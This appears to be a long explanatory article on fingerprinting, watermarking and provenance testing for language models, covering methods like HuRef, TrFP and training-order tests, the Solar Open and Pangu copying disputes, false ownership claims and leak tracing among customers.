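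Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, which measures how much each layer changes the list of numbers passing through it. For each question and layer, they record the size of the change relative to the incoming list, how this differs from the previous layer's value, and the list's total distance from its starting point. These measurements depend on the magnitudes of lists, not the order of their numbers, so shuffling has no effect. Among the same pairs, TrFP identified all the related ones without wrongly flagging any unrelated ones. Unrelated models still scored 0.248 on average, and the method has been tested only by its inventors.

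In He, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, the comparison needs far less data. The researchers break down the gate weights of each layer into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. They divide each strength by the total to get shares, s_i, and calculate

f = exp(−Σ s_i·ln s_i)

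If a layer has 64 directions of equal strength, f is 64, and if one direction accounts for almost all the strength, f is close to 1. Averaging f within each of eight groups of layers, from the first to the last, reduces a whole model to eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their sets of eight numbers.

On a set of 29 pairs, the spectral method separated related models from unrelated ones perfectly. Unrelated pairs scored at most 0.23 and related pairs at least 0.91, including pairs with quantised models and one with a model that had six of its 32 layers removed. HuRef also separated the 29 pairs perfectly, but REEF did not. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, the spectral method found 90% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged four of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%).

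Four is far more than we would expect by chance. If the eight numbers of unrelated models varied independently, a squared correlation above 0.9 would occur about once in 3,000 pairs. The matches probably occur because f rises and falls with depth in a similar way in many models, whoever trained them. He and colleagues treat the threshold only as an empirical setting and list accidental matches in large collections of models as a subject for further study.

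### The Solar Open dispute

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seokhyun, chief executive of South Korea's Sionic AI, publicly accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme that required them to train models from scratch, so it could have lost its place over the accusation. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights.

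LayerNorm weights rescale the numbers that pass through a layer, with one weight for each number. They start at 1 and normally stay positive, which makes cosine similarity a very bad way to compare them. The formula for two lists a and b, each with n numbers, is

cos = Σ a_i·b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

Suppose that the lists have nothing to do with each other, but both have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The sum on top is then about n·m², because the deviations from the average cancel out. Each sum of squares below is about n·(m² + s²). The result is

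cos ≈ m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

If the standard deviation is 18% of the average, the cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 0.0324), or about 0.97. That is very close to the figure Ko reported, and it requires only that both lists contain positive numbers that don't vary much.

Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each list's average before doing the same calculation. It therefore measures whether the same positions are above or below average in both lists, and it is close to zero for unrelated lists, however large their averages are.

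Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul, also broadcast on YouTube. Asia Business Daily reports that the company disclosed the model's entire training record. Its chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, said that LayerNorm weights would have a high cosine similarity in any two models, and compared the accusation to complaining that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had thought it right to raise the matter quickly, before further internal checks and cross-verification, because the model was under discussion at a national level.

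His company published a second analysis, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the original similarity as 0.99 and withdraws the conclusion. It adds the comparisons that the accusation lacked. INTELLECT-3, which another company openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, shows how similar a real derivative is. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE has no connection with GLM or Solar, so it indicates the similarity to expect by chance.

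| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Solar | Disputed | 0.95 on average; 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.01 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.02 |

Solar resembled GLM no more than Phi did. Layer position also made little difference. Sionic AI found an average cosine similarity of 0.950 between Solar and GLM layers with the same number, and 0.940 between layers with different numbers. In a derivative, layers with the same number would be clearly more similar than the rest.

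Sionic AI also checked whether INTELLECT-3 scored 1.00 only because its makers had left the LayerNorm weights untouched. It found that over 90% of these weights had changed in each of the first three layers, although the changes were tiny.

The second analysis removes the evidence against Upstage but does not by itself prove that Upstage trained Solar from scratch. Sionic AI points out that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model. A copier could also have reordered the numbers that pass between layers, which would lower the Pearson correlation to about zero even in a real copy. Upstage's training records were better evidence, because a company that had started from GLM would have had to forge the early ones.

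Ko's error was to report a similarity score without the scores of unrelated pairs, which are needed to interpret it. A cosine similarity of 0.97 between LayerNorm weights is expected even when the models are unrelated. But the same score between two large tables of ordinary weights, which are positive about as often as negative, would be overwhelming evidence of copying. One comparison with Phi would have shown the problem before the accusation was made.

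A second dispute in the same government programme ended differently. Critics compared the vision encoder in a Naver Cloud model with the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A vision encoder converts images into numbers for the language model. The cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation between the two encoders' weights were both close to 99%. The Pearson correlation subtracts the averages first, so the high score meant that the individual weights matched, which does not happen when models are trained separately. Naver acknowledged that it had used the outside encoder. The match covered only the encoder and was not evidence that Naver had copied the language model.

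Huawei's Pangu case is harder to judge. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. It had measured how widely the weights vary in certain parts of each layer, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer profiles. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building the model by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

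A correlation between averages or spreads is much weaker evidence than a match between individual weights. Many models may share the same general profile, as the false alarms from He and colleagues' spectral method suggest. Four of their 90 unrelated pairs had profiles that correlated more strongly than 0.927. Their method measures a different property of different weights, so that rate does not apply directly to Pangu, but it shows that a correlation this high is not enough evidence on its own.

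Yang and colleagues later tested the method behind the Pangu claim on models of known origin. At a false positive rate of 3%, it found between 83% and 92% of derivatives, depending on the source model. With a threshold fixed in advance, it classified 70% to 90% of cases correctly. The method detects real derivatives, but it makes too many mistakes to support an accusation of copying on its own.

### Evidence from the order of training

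If a suspected copy is available only as an online service, a developer can use the order of the original model's training examples as evidence. Language models memorise recent examples slightly better than older ones, and a derivative inherits this pattern. The method, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is named after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain under the new.

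The developer takes a sample of the original training examples and finds out how probable the suspect considers each one. If x_i is an example and t_i its position in the training order, the test statistic is the rank correlation between

log( p_suspect(x_i) / p_reference(x_i) ) and t_i

The reference is a model the developer knows to be unrelated. Dividing by its probabilities corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others, and reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

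Developers normally shuffle their data before training. A model unconnected to that training run cannot have learned anything about the shuffle, even if it learned from exactly the same texts, so any correlation with the shuffled order is due to chance. The false positive rate is exact, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, because the test compares the model with something random that the developer controls.

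The effect is very small, with Kuditipudi and colleagues finding correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 even when they tested the original model. But the evidence gets stronger with more examples, because a correlation of r over n examples gives a score of about r·√n standard deviations. A correlation of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from chance with 10,000 examples, where the score is one standard deviation, but the score rises to ten with 1,000,000 examples.

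The researchers tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers have published the training data in the order it was used. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia derivatives that escaped detection but had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The tests used about 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia derivative and 5 million for each OLMo derivative.

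The order test also revealed an error in the public documentation of one widely used Pythia model. It says that the developers removed duplicate texts from the training data, but the test showed, with a p-value of 10^−60, that the model had learned from the version with the duplicates.

Many services return only text, not probabilities. The researchers simulated this by estimating each probability from the suspect model's next-token predictions, and still obtained low p-values with a single query per prediction.

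Unlike a trigger, the training order does not have to stay secret for the test to be valid. But an outsider needs the training data to check the result, and many developers refuse to publish theirs for commercial reasons or for fear of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

Their method could also have distinguished Mistral's contribution to Miqu from Meta's. The test works for any stage of training in which the developer shuffled the data, so Mistral could have checked the leaked weights against the order of the data in its own later training. Someone who had only fine-tuned Llama 2 would not have had that order to present.

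The hardest case is when the developer can't query the suspect model and has only text that it may have written. Kuditipudi and colleagues retrained the last part of a model several times on reshuffled data, then checked whether the text was more probable under the original than under the retrained versions. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of about 0.0014, but the results varied widely because only two retrained versions were available. In the small-model experiments, the test stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original training used. Another test, which counts phrases shared with different parts of the training data, needs less computation but required several hundred thousand tokens even for an unaltered copy.

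### Evidence from answers

A developer without ordered training data can look for unusual answers that a derivative is likely to inherit, such as the shared mistakes that exposed Llama3-V. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) produces such answers on purpose, without changing the model.

They start with a multiple-choice question and pick an answer that the developer's model considers very unlikely. A search program then tries out strings of tokens in front of the question until the model switches to that answer. The log-odds L of an answer with probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)), and the researchers keep a prompt only if

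min( L with the string, −L without it )

is large enough. At a value of 2, for example, the chosen answer has a probability of at most 12% without the string and at least 88% with it. The search uses only the developer's model, so the string exploits peculiarities of that model's weights, and a model with other weights should be less likely to switch. To test a suspect, the developer sends it 20 such prompts and counts how often it gives the chosen answer.

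The researchers tested four source models against pools of 8 to 11 unrelated models and 9 to 16 derivatives. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. The AUC was 1 for three of the sources and 0.944 for Llama 3 8B. The best earlier method they tried averaged 0.913.

A high AUC does not guarantee strong evidence in a single case. Derivatives of Llama 3 gave the chosen answer to 45% of the prompts on average, or about nine out of 20, while unrelated models gave it to 29%. If an unrelated model had a 29% chance of giving the chosen answer to each prompt, it would do so for nine or more prompts in about one in 11 tests. For the fine-tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B, the averages were 68% and 10%, so an unrelated model would be extremely unlikely to match the derivatives' average by chance.

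The researchers also tried the method through a commercial API. They tested the source model itself, Llama 3 8B Instruct, rather than a derivative, and it gave the chosen answer to only 29% of the prompts. Three unrelated models gave it to between 0% and 12%, but three comparisons are too few to establish a false positive rate.

Wu and colleagues also found that their test can detect distillation, which they rightly present as a strength. They trained a Llama 2 model on a Mistral model's answers to about 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The AUC for the Llama 2 student rose from 0.31 to 0.88, even though it contained none of Mistral's weights. A high score is therefore consistent with either distillation or copying, and a developer who alleged copied weights would need another way to tell them apart.

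Yang and colleagues send the suspect model ordinary tasks in mathematics, programming and reasoning rather than unusual prompts. They then calculate how probable each token of its answers is under the developer's model and under three unrelated reference models. A small neural network, trained beforehand to recognise from these probabilities which model wrote an answer, needs no more than twenty queries to classify the suspect as closer to the developer's model or to the references. When a service picks tokens at random, the wording of an answer changes each time, but the pattern of probabilities is more stable.

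With thresholds set on separate models, the verdicts were right in 82% to 96% of cases across six source models. At a false positive rate of 3%, the method found all derivatives of Qwen 2.5 7B, 87% to 93% for four other models, and only 54% for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | What the developer needs from the suspect | Related models found | Unrelated models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | All 69 pairs | Exact rate, set by the chosen p-value |
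| HuRef, as tested by Tang and colleagues | Weights | 93.9% of 98 pairs | None of 672 |
| REEF, as tested by Tang and colleagues | Internal responses | All 98 pairs | All 672 |
| TrFP | Internal responses | All 98 pairs | None of 672 |
| He and colleagues | Weights | 90% of 30 pairs | 4.44% of 90 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities, or answers from which to estimate them | 35 of 41 at a p-value of 1 in 100 million | Exact rate, set by the chosen p-value |
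| Wu and colleagues | Answers | AUC of 0.944 to 1 | Depends on the threshold |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | 54% to 100% | 3% |

A false positive rate of 3% may be tolerable when a developer has reason to suspect one company, but a search of 1.5 million unrelated models would produce about 45,000 false alarms. Yang and colleagues recommend their method as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof". A developer can use a positive result from answers alone to decide whom to investigate, and then seek access to the weights or run the test on training order, where the chance of a false accusation is known.

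## Does the evidence survive changes, removal attempts and false claims?

People who download a model often compress it to fit their hardware or train it on their own documents, and most of them aren't trying to hide where it came from. Evidence of origin has to survive these changes to be useful. It also has to remain reliable when somebody disguises a copy or claims a model that someone else made.

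### Quantisation, fine-tuning and merging

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaFBench, a benchmark for comparing tests for intrinsic fingerprints under the same conditions. It contains 149 versions of seven well-known models with between 1.1 and 14 billion weights. Some are derivatives that other people published on Hugging Face. Others keep the original weights but run with different system prompts, different ways of picking tokens, or an added document search. The researchers compared each of 13 source models, mostly base and chat versions of the same models, with all 149 versions, giving 1,937 pairs.

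The table gives the AUC of six of the tests for each change. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of all related models that each test found when it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

| Test | What it examines | Fine-tuning | Adapters | Quantisation | Merging | Found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 94.3% |
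| The method behind the Pangu claim | Weights | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.2% |
| REEF | Internal responses | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 63.4% |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 22.7% |
| MET | Answers | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 25.3% |

The two tests that compare weights ranked every related model above every unrelated one for 12 of the 13 source models, and both did worse on the other, TinyLlama. The Pangu method did less well in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which used a different collection of models, so neither result shows how well the method works in general.

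The tests that use only a model's answers did little better than guessing on fine-tuned models. MET did poorly partly because it is designed to check whether an online service is running exactly the model it advertises, and a fine-tuned model is a different one. The last column makes these tests look better than they are, because it includes copies with unchanged weights.

Answers are especially poor evidence when the source is a base model, which simply continues text. TRAP, which searches for strings that make the source model give a chosen answer, had an AUC of 0.889 for the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B but only 0.504 for the base version. Shao and colleagues think chat models are easier to recognise because they answer more consistently.

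Later tests of models' answers have done better, though not consistently. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) introduced a test that estimates how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and evaluated it on LeaFBench. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own collection, it found between 39% and 52% of derivatives at a false positive rate of 3%. Their method, which compares token probabilities, found more derivatives for every source model. It scored quantised copies as close to the source, but gave lower scores to fine-tuned and merged ones. It found 69% of Qwen3 8B derivatives with three questions and 89% with 20.

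### Further pretraining and pruning

Most fine-tuning is light compared with the original training. Tang and colleagues tested six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B with much heavier fine-tuning. The table includes both versions of HuRef, the simple one and the one that resists shuffling. The bottom row gives the average score for pairs of unrelated models in the researchers' main experiment.

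| Derivative | Further training, in tokens | HuRef, simple | HuRef, shuffle-resistant | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chinese Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
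| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average unrelated pair | | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.728 | 0.248 |

All four tests gave nearly perfect scores after up to about two billion tokens of further training. After 500 billion, the shuffle-resistant version of HuRef detected almost nothing. The simple version still scored far above unrelated models, but it fails if someone has reordered the model's parts. A developer with access to the weights should therefore run more than one test. The test by Zhu and colleagues, for example, easily identified Llemma.

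REEF's high scores mean little here, because it also gives unrelated models high scores.

Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller or faster. Some methods set individual weights to zero, while others remove whole units or layers. Tang and colleagues tested the second, more drastic kind on versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had cut down to 2.7 and 1.3 billion weights. The simple version of HuRef gave these models scores of 0.02 to 0.03, no higher than unrelated models. The shuffle-resistant version gave them 0.29 to 0.57, well above chance but mostly below the usual threshold of 0.5. Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, gave at least 0.88.

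The shuffle-resistant version of HuRef scored two quantised models above 0.97 but failed on a quantised OLMo 2, which scored only 0.007. This was unexpected because HuRef had a perfect AUC for quantised models in LeaFBench. The simple version couldn't read the compressed format, so a developer would first have to convert the files back to ordinary numbers, as 152334H did with Miqu.

A high HuRef score doesn't prove that a particular model went into a merge, because the score may come from a shared ancestor. Tang and colleagues compared EvoLLM-JP 7B with the three models that its makers had merged, and the shuffle-resistant version of HuRef gave scores of 0.93 to 0.95. But all three models descend from Mistral 7B. People usually merge models with a common ancestor, because the weights of unrelated models don't line up. To show that HuRef can identify which models were merged, the researchers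 would have needed to compare EvoLLM-JP with Mistral 7B derivatives that its makers had not used.

Nearly all of these figures come from small models. The largest models have 14 billion weights in LeaFBench and 20 billion in Yang and colleagues' work. Tang and colleagues calculated the storage their fingerprints would need for a Kimi model with about a trillion weights, but they tested recognition only on models of up to 14 billion. Zhu and colleagues' result for Miqu, which has 70 billion weights, is one of the few for a larger model.

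### How embedded marks hold up

Further training weakens a mark made of secret numbers added to the weights. In the earlier example, a million marked weights gave an expected correlation score of 10. If further pretraining changes the weights ten times as much as that example assumed, the expected score drops to 1, which is useless as evidence. An expected score of 10 would then have required 100 million marked weights, because the score grows with the square root of their number. Large models have that many weights, but the developer has to decide how many to mark before releasing the model.

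Triggers can stop working one by one, so whether the evidence survives depends on how many matches the test requires. Suppose each of ten triggers has probability s of still working in an altered copy, independently of the others.

| s | Copies identified if two matches are enough | Copies identified if five are required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.2% |

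Requiring fewer matches catches more altered copies but raises the false positive rate. The developer can avoid this tradeoff by using more triggers. If 1,000 triggers each have a 10% chance of surviving, about 100 will still work, while an unrelated model that gave each registered answer with probability 0.014 would match only about 14. But the test exposes all 1,000 triggers to the suspect. Triggers may also fail together, for example when a new system prompt changes the style of every answer.

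Marks in a model's ordinary text don't depend on any single answer. Hwang and colleagues tested their marks in French on four models with three to nine billion weights. They varied how randomly the models picked tokens, added three system prompts (one told the model to advertise a chatbot company before answering), quantised the weights to 8 and 4 bits, and set half of them to zero. They also trained each model for one pass over a set of real French conversations, which affects the language that carries the mark. They counted a mark as robust only if its average score stayed above 4 under the most damaging of these changes. An unmarked model would exceed 4 about three times in 100,000.

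Each test used 1,000 questions. One of the gentler marks, which raised perplexity by 2%, scored 17.3 on an unaltered Llama model with eight billion weights. The score is proportional to the surplus of green tokens, so a change could remove about three-quarters of the surplus before the score fell to 4. The score also grows with the square root of the amount of text, so asking four times as many questions doubles it if the answers don't repeat one another too much.

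This is good evidence that such marks survive everyday use, but one pass through a set of conversations is much less training than CodeLlama received. Hwang and colleagues did not test merging or long further pretraining.

None of these changes was an attempt to destroy the evidence. Researchers generally conclude that informed opponents can weaken or remove many kinds of evidence, though this often makes the model somewhat worse. Tang and colleagues found, however, that keeping the test questions private helps considerably to protect the evidence.

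### Distillation

Quantised, fine-tuned, merged and pruned models all contain weights that came from the original. A distilled model need not contain any, and comparing its weights with the original's will then correctly find no relationship, no matter how similar the two models' answers are.

In LeaFBench, HuRef had a perfect AUC for distilled models. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the source's learned weights, so these models must have started from the source and then learned from another model's answers. DeepSeek made a model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by training a Llama model on answers from its own R1. A weight test connects it to Llama, whose weights it inherited, but not to R1.

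Secret triggers rarely carry over to a distilled model either. The imitator trains the new model on answers to prompts the imitator chose, which are very unlikely to include a string that only the developer knows. Without that string, the new model isn't trained to give the registered answer.

A mark in a model's ordinary answers can pass to an imitator, because the imitator trains on those answers. Hwang and colleagues mark a model using a form of distillation, in which one copy learns from another to favour green tokens. But the developer's copy learns from the other's full list of probabilities for every token, whereas a customer of an online service often gets only the text. An imitator who collected answers in English would also not pick up a mark confined to French. A developer worried about distillation would have to mark much more of the output and accept worse writing in more places.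 Hwang and colleagues did not test whether an outside imitator's model would acquire their mark.

Intrinsic similarities in answers can also pass to a distilled model, as Wu and colleagues found when they trained a Llama model on a Mistral model's answers. But similar answers don't show how the imitator obtained its training data. People publish a great deal of model-written text, so a company that trains its model on public web pages may give it another model's habits or mark without ever prompting that other model.

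### False claims

A developer has a motive to exaggerate, and the accused may be innocent. The calculations in the last two sections are valid only if the accuser chose the mark or the test without looking at the suspect model.

Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each of 1,000 unusual answers, so about ten will match by chance. Someone could find those ten, discard the other 990 and present them as secret triggers. By the earlier formula, even five matches out of ten would be extremely unlikely, but this accuser is certain to get all ten because they picked the ones that had already matched.

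The same goes for the other kinds of evidence. An unmarked model's text scores above 4 for about one green-list key in 30,000, so someone who tried that many keys on a competitor's text would expect to find one that passed. A false accuser who had the competitor's weights could subtract their own model's weights from them and call the difference a secret mark. They could also reorder their own model's hidden units to line up with the competitor's, which would invalidate the shuffling argument behind Zhu and colleagues' test. Even the order of training examples is reliable evidence only if the developer can show that they didn't invent it afterwards.

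A dated record made before the suspect model existed would rule out all of this. But *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dishonest accuser can succeed even with such a record, by registering a test that almost any model will pass. The experiments used image classifiers, which can give the wrong label when a photograph is changed slightly. The same altered photograph often misleads other classifiers in the same way. An accuser can prepare a set of such photographs, register them with their wrong labels as triggers, and wait for a competitor to release a model.

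The researchers tried this on six ways of proving ownership, including the one by Adi and colleagues. For that method and a standard set of small photographs, honest triggers produced the registered label at most 10% of the time in unrelated models and at least 48% of the time in real copies. The researchers set the threshold for calling a model a copy halfway between, at 29%. With the dishonest triggers, an innocent model with a different design and training data gave the registered label 94.3% of the time, a higher rate than the real copies had.

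The researchers also made a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces, without knowing its design or training data. Rekognition gave the registered labels for 68.4% of 100 altered photographs, well above the threshold of 42.4%. At thresholds set halfway, the false claims succeeded against all six methods in every experiment. Preparing a set of triggers took nine to 20 minutes, excluding the time to train the accuser's own models.

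These results don't transfer directly to language models, which can give far more answers than a classifier with two or ten labels. The accusers also had training data similar to the suspect's. But it is easy to find prompts that many language models answer alike. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, unrelated models gave the chosen answer to 29% of the prompts for Llama 3, even though nobody had tried to make them.

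*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three tests that compare two models' outputs on chosen inputs. When a false accuser had prepared the inputs, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. These tests are easy to fool because the accuser only has to find inputs on which most models agree. *FIT-Print* therefore proposes fixing a particular output in advance and requiring the suspect model to produce it, so that resembling the accuser's model is not enough.

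Assigning answers by a hash function, as Russinovich and colleagues do, also makes a false claim harder, but it does not remove the need for a dated record of the list of questions and answers. An accuser who has the suspect model can keep changing an unimportant detail in the list and hashing it again until enough answers match. With 256 possible answers, two or more of ten questions would match by chance about once in 1,500 attempts, which a computer can make in a moment. All ten would match about once in 10^24 attempts. The low threshold that helps to catch altered copies is therefore safe only if the accuser registered the list before seeing the suspect model.

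### From registration to disclosure

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer prove later that they had a secret on a certain date, without revealing it at the time. Suppose that a developer finishes a model in March and plans to release it in April. Before anyone outside the company receives a copy, the developer puts together a file with the company's name, the model's weights, the triggers and the registered answers. They add a long random number, r, and calculate

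c = H(name, weights, triggers, answers, r)

where H is a hash function. The result, c, is a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the triggers from it, and the random number prevents people from guessing them and checking whether the hash agrees. The developer can't change the file afterwards either, because changing even one letter would produce a different string. The developer publishes c somewhere that records the date reliably and keeps the file secret.

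In September, the developer suspects that a company is running a copy behind an online service. The developer gives the file to a neutral judge, who calculates its hash and finds that it matches the published one. The judge checks that c is older than any commitment by the accused company. The judge then runs the triggers on the registered weights, to confirm that the mark was there, and on the suspect service. The judge needs access only to the service's answers, and the company need not know about the test.

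Suppose the judge set a threshold of five matches out of ten before receiving any claims. The registered model gives all ten answers and the suspect gives seven, which passes. But the judge also has to run the triggers on unrelated models. If these give none or one of the answers, seven is strong evidence. If they also give seven, the triggers prove nothing and the judge should reject the claim.

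A judge needs to check both the date the triggers were registered and how unrelated models respond to them, because each check catches a kind of dishonesty that the other misses. The date prevents an accuser from fitting triggers to one particular suspect model. Testing unrelated models wouldn't reveal this, because they would fail such triggers. It would expose triggers that work on every model, which an accuser could have registered years before.

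Even both together are not perfect. Liu and colleagues point out that an accuser who could query the judge's unrelated models might prepare triggers that fail on those models and succeed on others. They suggest limiting how often people can bring claims, or making claims expensive. Using new or private models as controls would also help.

Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers. The developer would then have to get them from the judge before releasing each model, even though most models never end up in a dispute. With intrinsic fingerprints, the judge can wait for a dispute before choosing the test questions, because the developer doesn't have to train the model on them. The developer would still need a dated commitment to the weights.

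Accused companies can't easily protect themselves from false claims. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist altered photographs, the share of false triggers that worked fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the 29% threshold for Adi and colleagues' method. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

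Each test uses up triggers, so a developer who has many can divide them into groups, publish a separate commitment for each group, and open only one commitment in a dispute. The triggers in the other groups stay secret, and their commitments keep their original date.

All this depends on developers registering their models. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamped commitment when they wrote, and most of the methods they surveyed didn't mention timestamps. Registration also needs a timestamping service that both sides trust.

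### When two parties show marks in the same model

Someone who copies a marked model can add a mark of their own. Both sets of triggers then work in the copy, so each party can demonstrate its own mark, and a test for either mark alone can't settle the dispute.

If both parties registered, the judge can compare the dates. A copier has to obtain the model before marking it, so a developer who registered before giving anyone access will always have the earlier commitment. A claim based on a supposed mark extracted from the finished model fails for the same reason. Comparing dates doesn't protect a developer who never registered, since the copier may then hold the only commitment. That developer would have to rely on other dated records, such as the original upload to Hugging Face.

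Developers normally save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages of training. Comparing them can show which mark was added first, even when one party has no commitment. The original developer can produce a version that contains their mark but not the copier's. The copier started from a marked model, so every version they have should contain the developer's mark, unless they managed to remove it. A checkpoint's date is only as reliable as the record that supports it, so developers can register a hash of each checkpoint during training.

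A longer record is harder to fake. Liu and colleagues describe proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves intermediate models and the data used between them, and a judge repeats parts of the training to check whether one saved model leads to the next. The method's inventors claimed only that a forger would have to do as much work as the original developer, and other researchers later produced valid-looking records with less. Proof-of-learning also proves the history of only one exact model, so the developer needs another test to connect an altered copy to it. Upstage's training record was useful in the Solar Open dispute because the question was whether the company had trained its own model, not whether someone else had copied it.

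A model can contain two developers' marks without either developer lying. If Meta had marked Llama 2 and Mistral had then marked the model it trained from those weights, Miqu could have contained both marks, and both companies' claims would have been true. A merge of two marked models can also contain both marks, even though neither developer copied the other. The earlier date shows whose mark came first. To find out who contributed what, the judge also needs to know how the model was made and what the licences allowed.

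## Can a mark show who leaked the model?

When LLaMA leaked, nobody disputed that it was Meta's. The open question was who had passed it on, which proof of ownership can't show. If a developer gives all its customers the same marked model, the mark in a leaked copy doesn't narrow down the source. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which designs marks for models that several organisations train together, therefore treats proving ownership and identifying a recipient as separate capabilities.

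To find the source, the developer has to put a different recipient mark in each customer's copy and keep a record of who received which copy. If someone mixes up two entries in the record, even an accurate test will point to the wrong customer. The record should also cover copies used by the developer's own staff and contractors, since leaks can start there too.

### Twenty customers

The correlation score, which measures whether a secret list of random numbers is present in a model's weights, can identify individual copies of a model as well as the model itself. A developer with 20 customers generates a different random list, or vector, for each customer and adds it to that customer's copy. When the developer finds a leaked copy, it calculates a score for each of the 20 vectors. Suppose a vector's score averages 10 standard deviations when the vector is present and zero when it is absent,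 and the developer names any customer whose score is above 6.

An absent vector scores above 6 about once in a billion tests. With 20 vectors, the chance of wrongly naming anyone is about 2 in 100 million. The real source would score below 6 and go unidentified about once in 30,000 leaks.

Customers can get round this by working together. If three of them average their copies, weight by weight, the result should work as well as any of the originals, because the copies differ only in their marks. But each of the three vectors is now present at only a third of its strength, so each score falls to about 3.3. The developer can lower the threshold to 3.1 to catch them, at a price:

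| Threshold | Chance of naming at least one of the three | Chance of naming an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 1% | About 2 in 100 million |
| 3.1 | About 93% | About 2% |

A developer might accept a 2% risk when deciding whom to question, but hardly when accusing a paying customer.

The developer can solve this problem by marking more weights before sending out the copies. The score grows with the square root of the number of marked weights, so marking nine times as many would give a score of 30 for a single leaker and 10 for each of three colluders, and the threshold could stay at 6. In general, a mark needs c² times as many weights to survive averaging c copies together.

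The vectors should also overlap. If each customer's mark were in different weights, three colluders could restore the original model exactly by comparing their copies and keeping, for each weight, the value that at least two of them shared.

Averaging was already a known attack on marked images and recordings when Trappe, Wu and Liu designed marks to withstand it. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the attack also works on image-generating models. By averaging their copies, two customers can produce a model whose mark does not reliably match either of theirs. The paper proposes building the copies so that combining them produces a useless model, instead of trying to trace the colluders afterwards.

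### Codes that withstand collusion

Distributors of films, music and software had this problem long before language models existed. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw (1998) proposed hiding a different string of symbols, called a codeword, in each copy. They designed the codewords so that colluders could not disguise themselves by mixing their copies.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the idea with film reviewers who receive differently marked previews. Reviewers who compare their copies can spot the scenes that differ and assemble a new version from a mix of them. But they can't see a mark in a scene that is the same in all their copies, so they leave it in. With well-chosen codewords, enough marks remain to identify at least one of the reviewers.

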